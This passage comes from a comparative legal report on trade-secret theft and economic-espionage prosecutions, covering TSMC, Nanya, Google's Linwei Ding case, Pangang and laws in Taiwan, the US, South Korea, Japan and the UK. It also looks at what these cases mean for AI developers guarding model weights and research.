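The legislature wrote the core-technology offences mainly with China in mind, but the first case to fit that purpose came only on 20 July 2026, when prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager surnamed Chen (unrelated to Chen Li-ming) under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act. They are seeking seven years in prison. According to the available reports from that month, no court had yet ruled on the charges.

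Prosecutors allege that between May 2023 and February 2024 the deputy manager worked with Ding Xiaohu, a Chinese national with a Hong Kong passport, to set up a semiconductor materials analysis company in China and recruit Taiwanese chip engineers. To impress Chinese investors and technical experts, he allegedly made unauthorised copies of 21 confidential TSMC documents, some containing core-technology secrets, according to Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026) reported that investigators believe Ding took instructions from a body of the Chinese military and recruited the deputy manager through an intermediary. Ding died in detention before prosecutors could charge him in this case.

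According to the prosecutors, nothing reached China. TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated and recovered all 21 documents. But the deputy manager had taken the copies home to study. Recovering them would not erase what he had learned, although no one has publicly alleged that he passed any of it on.

Accounts differ on how the case reached the authorities. Domino Theory's *Taiwan issues first national security indictment for TSMC leak to China* reports that TSMC alerted them after noticing irregular use of its internal storage system. Liu's article and techsoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* (2026) trace the investigation to a separate spy inquiry into Ding. The techsoda article adds that investigators found the link to TSMC in evidence they had seized. The two accounts can both be true if TSMC's monitoring caught the copying without revealing the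 plan for China, and counter-intelligence work identified the alleged buyer.

Without such an inquiry, it can be hard to prove that someone intended to use secrets in China. Even a company with detailed records of what an engineer opened may know little about where he planned to take it. TIPO's *營業秘密精選判決彙編* (2026), a digest of trade-secret rulings, includes a May 2025 case in which the court rejected the heavier charge of copying secrets for use in mainland China because it found no proof that a former employee had left to work on a Chinese company's technology. 智慧財產及商業法院's *刑事裁定 113年度刑營訴字第24號*, an earlier order in the same case, names TSMC as the victim.

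The dates may also matter in the new case, because the alleged plot began seven months before the core-technology offences took effect and continued for about two months afterwards. The defence could argue that documents copied before the offences took effect fall under the Trade Secrets Act alone.

### Nanya and Intel

On 10 August 2026 prosecutors in New Taipei indicted a former senior engineer at the memory-chip maker Nanya Technology. They accuse the engineer of secretly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026). The alleged method resembles the one in the Tokyo Electron case, in that someone who can film a screen does not need to download the file.

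The Intel matter concerns Lo Wei-jen, who was a senior vice-president at TSMC until he retired in July 2025 at 75. TSMC had moved him in March 2024 to an advisory unit with no authority over research. TSMC says he continued to ask research teams for meetings and for material on processes they were developing. At his exit interview he said he would join an academic institution. By the end of October he was at Intel, where he had worked for 18 years before joining TSMC.

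TSMC sued him in November 2025, and the authorities searched his home. Press reports claim that he left with dozens of boxes of notes on the 2-nanometre process, but no court is known to have found this. Tom's Hardware reported that the lawsuit and a national security inquiry were still under way in July 2026. No indictment had been reported by then.

Chang Chung-hsin suggests that if Lo did take secrets to Intel, he might have committed the gravest core-technology offence, because the US government owns about 10 per cent of the company. This seems doubtful, because a 10 per cent stake would not normally give the government control in substance. Chang also doubts that Taiwanese investigators could gather much evidence in the United States, and says prosecutors would struggle without TSMC's cooperation, even for offences that do not require a complaint. A company that fears further exposure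 of its secrets could therefore hinder such a case by not cooperating.

Lo's seniority illustrates a weakness in access controls. A research team can easily refuse a junior engineer but may hesitate to refuse a senior vice-president. The same problem could arise at an AI laboratory when a founder or chief scientist asks to see work outside their own project.

### Case numbers and ordinary sentences

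Few trade-secret cases receive this much attention. According to TIPO's prosecution statistics, district prosecutors closed 114 trade-secret cases in the first eight months of 2025, about 3 per cent of the 3,413 intellectual property cases they closed, and 113 in the same period of 2024. The figures exclude the national security cases described above, which a branch of the High Prosecutors' Office handles.

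The statistics also do not show how many of the 114 cases ended in an indictment. Across all intellectual property cases, prosecutors brought charges or asked for a summary judgment in 11 per cent and decided not to indict in 58 per cent. But 95 per cent of those cases concerned trademarks or copyright, so the percentages are weak evidence about trade secret cases.

TIPO's digest summarises 36 of the 58 civil and criminal trade-secret rulings that its search found for 2025, across all levels of court. Several rulings can belong to a single dispute, so dividing convictions by indictments would not give a meaningful conviction rate. Neither publication gives a typical sentence.

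Individual judgments suggest that ordinary sentences can be far shorter than those in the Tokyo Electron case. In June 2025, the Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院, *刑事判決 110年度智訴字第1號*) sentenced an engineer to one year in prison and fined him NT$1.2 million. It fined his new employer NT$5 million. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院, *刑事判決 113年度刑營訴字第14號*) gave a suspended sentence of eight months to a project manager who had copied secrets about battery materials for his future career and pleaded guilty. Both convictions were for basic trade-secret theft. Two cases are too few to establish an average, but they show how much a sentence can depend on whether the technology is listed and whether the defendant intended to use the secret abroad.

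Other cases have taken much longer. The case numbers in the Hsinchu judgment go back to 2019, six years before the sentence. The chip-packaging company Chipbond filed a complaint against a supplier of electronic materials, and 臺灣高雄地方法院's *刑事裁定 108年度聲判字第101號* lists prosecution files on that complaint from 2016 onwards. Prosecutors declined to indict, and in October 2025 the court refused to let Chipbond bring a private prosecution.

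### Would an AI developer catch the thief?

No Taiwanese prosecution over the theft of AI software, research or model weights appears to have become public. In the closest recent case, prosecutors charged nine people, including a manager at the chip designer Nvidia, over illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China and an attempt to send another 56 failed. The case concerns exports of finished machines, so it does not show how a court would treat the theft of a model or training method.

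The TSMC cases are a better guide to the theft of documents than of model weights. Nobody can photograph terabytes of weights page by page, so a company guarding them would look for large transfers. But a few photographs may be enough to steal a design note on a new training method. If TSMC needed almost two years to act on the photographs of its 2-nanometre files, a smaller AI developer might not notice the theft of an algorithmic insight until after others had discovered it independently.

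TSMC's monitoring can raise a thief's chance of being convicted and lower the chance that the theft succeeds. In the Tokyo Electron case, it raised the chance of conviction, but only after Chen had delivered the pictures. In the China case, if the prosecutors are right, it also stopped the documents from reaching their destination.

A start-up or a university would find it difficult to copy TSMC's system. TSMC restricts each document to the people who need it, so unusual reading stands out. AI researchers often browse one another's code and notes, so an alert for reading widely would probably produce many false alarms. A university laboratory may also have visitors and students working on their own computers, which it cannot monitor as closely as an employer monitors company laptops.

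Weak controls can also leave a developer without a trade secret to defend. TIPO's digest contains 16 rulings on secrecy measures, and the court found the measures inadequate in 11 of them. TIPO selected these rulings, so the share is not a failure rate for all companies. One biotechnology company had confidentiality agreements and software that recorded what employees did on their computers. It lost because it had not set individual access rights, and staff in any role could open material in a shared cloud folder.

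A company can meet the standard without a system like TSMC's. The electric-scooter maker Gogoro met it with the business version of Google's office software, using passwords, different access levels for staff and a rule that employees had to request permission before copying files to a USB stick. A start-up or university laboratory could afford similar measures. These would help it prove that it had a trade secret, but would probably not reveal that a researcher with permission to open a file was photographing the screen.

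## Proving theft for a foreign government in the United States

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the American crimes of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Unlike Taiwan's laws, it has no intermediate offence for taking a secret abroad. Prosecutors ended up with only the theft convictions against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, who was sentenced to just under a year.

### What each crime requires

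Economic espionage, under section 1831, carries a heavier penalty than trade-secret theft, under section 1832, and requires different proof. For trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the thief wanted someone other than the owner to profit and knew or intended that the owner would suffer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). For economic espionage, they must instead show that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign state, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*.

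| | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Who benefits | Intent that anyone other than the owner gains economically | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent benefits in any way |
| Harm to the owner | Intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | Not required |
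| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service used, or meant for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if higher | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss if higher |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | The highest of $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | The highest of $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss |

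A foreign instrumentality is any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned chipmaker qualifies, and a public university probably does too. A private company does not qualify merely because it is Chinese.

An appeals court once held that the commerce requirement in section 1832 limited the section to secrets related to products meant for sale, which excluded software that a company used only internally. In 2012 Congress extended the law to secrets related to products and services used in commerce. The change matters to AI developers, who rarely sell the software they use to train their models.

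Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner lost anything. Lawyers disagree on whether they must show that the thief knew the information was a trade secret or only that he knew it was proprietary.

Attempt and conspiracy charges do not require the information to be a trade secret, provided that the defendant reasonably believed it was. An undercover agent could therefore offer worthless documents to a suspected buyer. But a charge of attempted economic espionage would still require proof that the buyer intended or knew that a foreign state would benefit.

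### How Ding copied the files

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped graphics chips run AI jobs efficiently, so he had legitimate access to confidential material about the company's data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates his first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last in the main series to 2 May 2023. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. A Google security manager testified that this copying and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

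Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, and based the case on 105 of them, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. These described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a network card. They were much closer to AI research than the chip-manufacturing secrets in Taiwan's leading cases, but none of the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment covered model weights.

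Google monitored certain data transfers and logged uploads to outside storage. It compared employees' login locations with the doors where they used their badges, and limited network access for staff travelling to China. Even so, Google did not discover Ding's series of uploads until 19 months after the first one.

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, sent emails about an offer to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. That October he went to China for five months, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

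Google caught Ding only after he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He did not mention the earlier files. About three weeks later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The company locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The same search on 8 December would presumably have found them too.

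The delay almost let Ding leave the country. After the interview, he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned. The FBI searched his home on 6 January. Google's cameras had recorded another employee scanning his badge on three days when Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies that employee as one of Ding's former interns.

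### Whether the documents were secret

To convict Ding of either crime, the jury had to find that the documents contained trade secrets. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 people could open many of the documents, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already disclosed part of the information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Fondo said nobody seemed to understand Google's system for labelling confidential files.

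The indictment, by contrast, describes Google's security as including guards, badge readers, two-step log-ins, confidentiality agreements and compulsory training. It also alleges that only employees whose work related to the secrets could see them. The jury sided with the prosecution on all seven categories.

This verdict may reassure AI laboratories that give their researchers broad access to internal material, especially since the Taiwanese court ruled against a biotechnology company whose staff could all open a shared folder. American courts have been fairly relaxed about access inside a company. The Congressional Research Service notes that one appeal court, in a case about Goodyear's tyre-making machines, wrote that a company need not keep its employees "in the dark" about machines they need for their work. But that reasoning is hard to extend to 160,000 people, so a developer would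 be unwise to treat Google's level of access as safe.

The two sides also disagreed about what the documents were worth. Prosecution experts testified that a rival could use them to skip much of the design work for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years. A defence expert said that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that competitors would gain little. The prosecution did not need to show that the documents were enough to replicate the technology, because a trade secret's value can be potential rather than actual.

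### The espionage verdict and the acquittal

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Prosecutors had charged him twice for each category of secrets, once with theft and once with economic espionage. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

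The evidence that China would benefit came from Ding's efforts to build up Zhisuan. A presentation in November 2023 cited Chinese government policies that encouraged AI development. In December he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. A company memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among its intended customers. Prosecutors told the jury he had planned to help two state-controlled bodies by working on an AI supercomputer for them and developing custom chips with them. In the government's view, he had betrayed his employer and put America's technological lead at risk while pursuing ventures aligned with Chinese state policy.

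The defence replied that Ding had never used the documents, sold them or given them to anyone, and Fondo told the jury that the government was asking them to speculate.

The law does not require that the secrets reach a foreign government. PYMNTS's *Judge Allows Case Against Ex-Google Engineer Accused of AI Espionage to Proceed* (2025) reports that when Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges in June 2025, the judge concluded that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft and that the benefit could be strategic or reputational. Ding's narrower reading had some support in earlier appeal decisions. The comment on the Ninth Circuit's model instruction quotes them as saying that section 1831 is for cases with evidence of intelligence activity sponsored or coordinated by a foreign government.

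Chhabria let the charges go to trial, but he already doubted that Ding had wanted to benefit China rather than himself. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360. After the trial, he rejected a defence claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

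The espionage counts eventually failed mainly because of their dates. Like the theft counts, they covered conduct from June 2022 to 17 April 2023. The evidence of Ding's interest in working with state bodies came from September to December 2023, at least four months after the last charged upload. A thief's purpose can change in that time, particularly when he is starting a company and looking for customers. Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* that Chhabria said at a June 2026 hearing that it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from his actions in September or October.

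The prosecutors answered that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies from the start, since he later tried to do so. Chhabria thought this too great a leap. The prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. Evidence of state links existed by then, so the dates would match if the download was part of the crime. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a new theft, and said the government had not presented it to the jury as one. Fondo said prosecutors could have avoided the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

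Prosecutors might also have avoided the timing problem when they drafted the indictment. Section 1831 covers anyone who possesses a trade secret knowing it to be stolen, so a separate count could have accused Ding of possessing the files in December 2023 for China's benefit. That would at least have put his conduct and the evidence of his intentions in the same month. Chhabria might still have rejected the count, because he doubted the evidence of motive as well as the timing.

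On 29 June 2026, Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Chhabria postponed the espionage question until 20 August, and then acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding planned to hand secrets to an official. At most, Chhabria found, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

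That last point is debatable. A company that sells a state laboratory a better computer also benefits the laboratory, and section 1831 applies to a thief who knows this, even if he cares only about the money. A founder who had already lined up state customers when he took the files could therefore be guilty without any loyalty to China. In Ding's case, there was too little evidence that he had such a plan when he uploaded the files.

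Acquittals of this kind are unusual, because a judge must conclude that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. Miller (2026) reports in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* that Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) suggest in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken the proof. Someone who clumsily approaches state bodies leaves less evidence of a real connection than someone who signs a contract with them.

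### Less than a year in prison

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*), only slightly more than the annual salary Rongshu had offered. Miller reports a fine of $2,500 and Business Today (2026, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*) reports $25,000, both far below the maximum fine.

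After the January verdict, Ding faced up to 70 years for the theft counts and 105 for espionage (The Washington Times, 2026), which add up to a theoretical maximum of 175 years. The acquittal removed the 105 years but does not explain the short sentence, since Chhabria could still have imposed ten years for a single theft.

His earlier rulings suggest some possible reasons. He did not believe that Ding had been acting for China, and according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The defence had also maintained throughout that nobody ever used the documents. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the sentence was expected to depend partly on how the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges consult, treated the value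 of the stolen material. If the judge shared some of the defence expert's doubts about that value, that would help explain a short sentence.

Other thieves have received much longer sentences for the same crime. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company, including some on technology for detecting missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice, a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and fined him $100,000. His sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's, although a jury had convicted Ding on seven counts. The military use of the technology is a likely reason. A court can therefore treat a theft as a serious national security matter even if prosecutors do not charge economic espionage.

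Ding was appealing his conviction in October 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government may appeal against the acquittal, but it had not announced a decision when The Next Web reported on the ruling. In October the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

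### Pangang and Walter Liew

A benefit to a foreign state should be easier to prove when the defendant is a company that the state owns, but prosecutors may then struggle to bring that company to trial. In 2012 they charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three of its subsidiaries with economic espionage. It was the first prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act of a company owned by the Chinese government, according to the American law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The trial began 14 years later, and the government dropped the case within a week.

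The secrets concerned a method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, developed by the American chemical company DuPont, and were unrelated to AI. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had wanted the method since the early 1990s and found a supplier in Walter Liew, an engineer based in California. Liew recruited DuPont employees to steal the technology. Between 1998 and 2011, he allegedly carried out contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, which used the technology to design production lines in China.

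The first obstacle was serving the summons that begins a criminal case against a company. The federal rules at the time did not provide a clear way to deliver one to a foreign company with no agent or address in the United States. Prosecutors tried serving an American affiliate, but the court repeatedly ruled that this was not enough. The difficulty helped prompt a change to the rules in 2016.

The Pangang companies then argued that they had immunity as part of a foreign state. The Economic Espionage Act and the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act both use the term "instrumentality" but define it differently. Control or sponsorship by a foreign government is enough under the espionage act, while the immunities act requires the state to directly own a majority of the company. China's government did not directly own a majority of the Pangang companies, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal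 court for the western states, rejected their claim in 2021. The companies tried again under older common-law rules, but the court rejected that argument in 2025 because they had not shown that they performed functions like those of a government agency.

These rulings remain in force and will help prosecutors in later cases. Many companies have close enough ties to a foreign state to count as its instrumentality under the Economic Espionage Act, but not close enough to have immunity. An AI company that a state controls through a chain of holding companies could fall into this group.

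When the trial opened on 7 July 2026, the alleged events were between 15 and 28 years old, and prosecutors had to prove what people in China had known and intended. On 13 July, without giving a reason, they asked the court to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which prevents them from bringing the charges again. The judge agreed the same day. Sidley suggests that the age of the evidence and the cross-border conduct had made the case very hard to prove. It also notes that the Justice Department's priorities had changed since 2022, when it ended the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions over Chinese espionage.

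In Liew's own case, by contrast, prosecutors indicted him in 2011, a jury convicted him in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He lived in California, so prosecutors could readily bring him to court. The alleged contracts also linked the stolen technology directly to state-owned buyers while the theft was still going on. Prosecutors had no comparable record of Ding's dealings in the months when he uploaded Google's files.

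### Why a higher maximum may add little

Liew's sentence shows that economic espionage can lead to a long prison term. But its deterrent effect also depends on the chance of proving the foreign benefit. In years of prison, the expected punishment is

p × (T + q × D)

where p is the chance of a conviction for theft, T the sentence for theft alone, q the chance that prosecutors can also prove the benefit to a foreign state, and D the additional time for economic espionage.

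Suppose an engineer puts the chance of conviction at 30 per cent and expects a sentence of two years for theft or six for espionage, so that D, the difference, is four years. If prosecutors can prove the foreign benefit in a quarter of such cases, the expected punishment is 0.3 × (2 + 0.25 × 4), or 0.9 years. The espionage law accounts for 0.3 years of that, or less than four months. Raising the espionage sentence from six years to eight would add less than two months. Doubling the chance of proving the foreign benefit would add almost four, and doubling the chance of conviction would add nearly 11. These numbers are invented, but with any similar figures the maximum sentence matters less than detection and proof.

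Congress could raise q by making the foreign element easier to prove. For example, it could follow Taiwan and punish theft for use abroad more heavily, whoever receives the secret. Ding's statements to investors about copying Google's technology in China would have been strong evidence for such a charge. The usual minimum for that offence under Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act is one year, a day more than Ding received. But the heavier penalty would also apply when no foreign government was involved.

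Prosecutors can also do more under current law by looking for state links early and matching each charge to the period their evidence covers. They depend on the developer for much of that evidence. Ding's emails and company documents held better clues to his plans than Google's upload logs, but Google did not start looking into his business in China until he was about to leave.

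## Laws and sentences in South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union

South Korea, Japan and Germany all punish trade-secret theft more heavily if the secret is meant for use abroad. Prosecutors there do not have to prove that a foreign government benefits, as American prosecutors tried and failed to do in the case against Linwei Ding. The United Kingdom does require a link to a foreign power. The European Union has harmonised only civil remedies, so each member state sets its own criminal penalties. The best-known cases in these countries concern chips, chemicals and aerospace research rather than AI models, and most of the sentences are far below the maximum.

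### South Korea

South Korea has two main laws against this kind of theft. The Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act covers trade secrets of every kind and allows up to 15 years in prison if the secret is for use abroad. The Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology has harsher penalties for technologies that the government has designated as "national core technologies". Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) gives the penalty for taking one of these for use abroad as at least three years in prison plus a fine. The provision sets no maximum prison term, so the Criminal Act's general limit of 30 years applies.

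Under South Korea's technology act, the recipient can be a private company. The act aims to stop vital technologies from reaching foreign countries or corporations without the government's knowledge, according to the introduction to *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The act protects listed technologies whether or not they are trade secrets, whereas in Taiwan the stolen information must also be a trade secret.

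Amendments to the technology act that took effect on 22 July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking a core technology from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (between US$4 million and US$5 million), according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025) reports that prosecutors now have to prove only that the thief knew the technology would be used abroad, whereas previously they had to prove that he acted for that purpose. An engineer who sold a process to a broker could once have argued that he only wanted the money and did not care where the process went, but that argument no longer helps him if he knew that the broker's client was in China.

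It is less clear whether the act's heaviest penalties would apply to the theft of an AI model. Asia Business Daily's *Fines Up to 6.5 Billion Won for Overseas Leakage* reports that the ministry in charge, when announcing the higher fines, gave semiconductors, displays, shipbuilding and cars as examples of core technologies. AI was not among the examples, but they were not a full list. The amendments offer a way to settle this before a theft. According to Chambers, the authorities can now require an organisation to have the government determine whether it holds a core technology, and the organisation must register if it does.

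Thefts may also fall under the Criminal Act and a separate law on strategic industries. The law firm Hwawoo advises companies to classify their information in advance because these laws overlap. It also reports that the National Intelligence Service plans to treat unauthorised disclosures of sensitive information as serious espionage offences.

South Korea's sentencing commission has tried to bring actual sentences closer to the maximum. The table shows its recommended ranges for trade-secret theft within the country before and after July 2024, as given in Managing IP's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*.

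| Type of case | Before July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | Up to 10 months | 6 to 18 months |
| Standard | 8 months to 2 years | 10 months to 3 years |
| Aggravated | 1 to 4 years | 2 to 5 years |

The ranges for theft for use abroad are higher. In the worst cases involving core technologies, the commission recommends up to 18 years.

The most prominent prosecutions concern Samsung's 18-nanometre process for making DRAM, the working memory of computers. Prosecutors say former employees took it to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker. One of them, an engineer surnamed Jeon, had spent almost three decades at Samsung. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that he told a court in 2026 that CXMT had relied on leaked Samsung technology, which saved it years of research. CNews' *Дерзкий китайский новичок,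 покоривший мировой рынок DRAM, использовал украденные у Samsung технологии* (2026), a Russian report on the testimony, gives his sentence as seven years.

Appeals were still under way that autumn. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that a former Samsung manager, who had received a heavy sentence at trial for passing on the 18-nanometre process, admitted wrongdoing for the first time at an appeal hearing in September. He told the court that the process CXMT used was Samsung's.

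LexBlog reports that, in a case about the same technology, South Korea's Supreme Court held that acquiring, using and disclosing a trade secret are separate crimes that courts must examine individually. Under this ruling, if an engineer copies a file for his own reference and decides a year later to give it to a competitor, his innocent reason for copying it does not settle whether the disclosure was a crime.

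A former employee of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix received a much shorter sentence. While working at its office in China, he printed or photographed documents from the company's internal server about image sensors of the kind used in smartphone cameras, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information* (2026). He leaked them to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon. In August 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that the Seoul High Court had upheld his 18-month prison sentence. Press accounts describe the image-sensor documents as trade secrets, whereas the Samsung process was a national core technology, and this may partly explain why the sentences differed.

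### Japan

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act allows up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to 20 million yen, or both, for stealing a trade secret. If the secret is for use outside Japan, the maximum fine rises to 30 million yen (about US$200,000) for individuals and from 500 million to 1 billion yen for companies, but the maximum prison term stays the same. Prosecutors must show that the thief wanted an unlawful gain or meant to harm the holder of the secret. They do not have to prove any benefit to a foreign state, and they do not need a complaint from the victim.

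These penalties do not depend on an official list of technologies, so the same range applies to an AI model as to a chemical process. A separate law, in force since May 2025, punishes leaks of economic-security information with up to five years in prison. It covers only information that the government holds and has designated, so it would rarely protect a private developer's weights or training methods.

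Japan's best-known recent case involves Quan Hengdao, a Chinese scientist who had worked for more than 20 years at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), one of the country's largest public research organisations. He was also a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, according to Chemistry World. Police told AFP that in April 2018 he used his work email account to send a company in China data on making a fluorine compound. They arrested him in June 2023. In February 2025 the Tokyo District Court gave him a suspended sentence of two and a half years in prison and fined him 2 million yen, California Insider reported.

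Quan did little to hide what he was doing, since an email from a work account leaves a record with the employer, but more than five years passed before his arrest and almost seven before his sentence. Some AI training methods would become obsolete in that time. His post in Beijing might have helped American prosecutors show a link to the Chinese state, but the Japanese charge did not depend on it.

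Many possible cases never reach a court because the company did too little to protect its information. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes a group of incidents at prominent Japanese companies in which people took very large amounts of information over a long period. The companies investigated and concluded that this did not infringe trade secrets, partly because they had not managed the information as secret. None of the incidents led to a lawsuit.

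### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom had no specific crime of stealing trade secrets until December 2023. English courts do not treat confidential information as property that a person can steal. In *Oxford v Moss*, a case from the late 1970s, a student who obtained an exam paper in advance was therefore not guilty of stealing the information in it. Prosecutors can charge an employee with fraud or a hacker with unauthorised access to a computer, but a rival who obtains a secret may face only a civil suit.

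Section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023* (2023) changed this for thefts linked to foreign states. It applies to anyone who obtains, copies, records, keeps or discloses a trade secret without permission and who knows or ought to know that they lack it. The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison, a fine, or both. The offence is not limited to listed technologies. Its definition of a trade secret covers "any information, document or other article" with commercial value that depends on secrecy, so it would include model weights and training methods.

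The British definition covers information that someone could reasonably expect to be protected, even if its holder did not protect it. This is easier to meet than the usual international test. The Taiwanese biotechnology company that lost its case because all its staff could open a shared folder might have met the British definition.

Prosecutors must also satisfy the "foreign power condition". The barrister Jonathan Hall, who reviews the act for Parliament, describes two ways to do so in *State Threats Legislation in 2024* (Hall, 2025). The first is to show that the person acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, which includes acting under its direction, with its funding or in collaboration with it. Prosecutors must then also show that the person knew of the connection or ought reasonably to have known. The second is to show that the person intended to benefit a foreign power, even if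 they acted alone. The foreign government does not need to know about the theft, and prosecutors do not need to identify which government the thief had in mind.

State-owned companies do not count as foreign powers under the act, so an engineer who steals for one is guilty only if the company is acting for its government or the engineer intends to benefit that government. American law is broader, because a company that a foreign government owns or controls can itself count as the beneficiary. As in the United States, keeping a stolen secret can be enough for a charge.

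The act also covers thefts committed abroad. A hacker in another country who copies weights from a company incorporated in London can be guilty. If the hacker takes them from a French company, the offence applies only if some of the conduct takes place in the United Kingdom. Hall notes that reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, is generally lawful. A firm accused of distilling a rival's AI model might argue that studying the model's answers is similar, although the developer's terms of use may forbid it.

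Hall called the wider legislation "largely untested" in December 2025. By early December 2026, no charge under section 2 appeared to be public. The government publishes no regular statistics on the act comparable to those for terrorism, so an unreported case is possible.

Prosecutors have used other parts of the act. In September 2026 they charged a man with assisting a foreign intelligence service, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man charged with National Security Act offences* (2026). The CPS's *Two men charged with National Security Act offence* describes a similar charge against two men accused of scouting targets in the United Kingdom for Iran. In October, police charged a member of the Royal Navy with obtaining protected information and preparing to disclose it for a foreign power's benefit, according to Reuters' *UK police charge member of Royal Navy under National Security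 Act* (2026). That offence covers information restricted to protect the United Kingdom's safety or interests, and its maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

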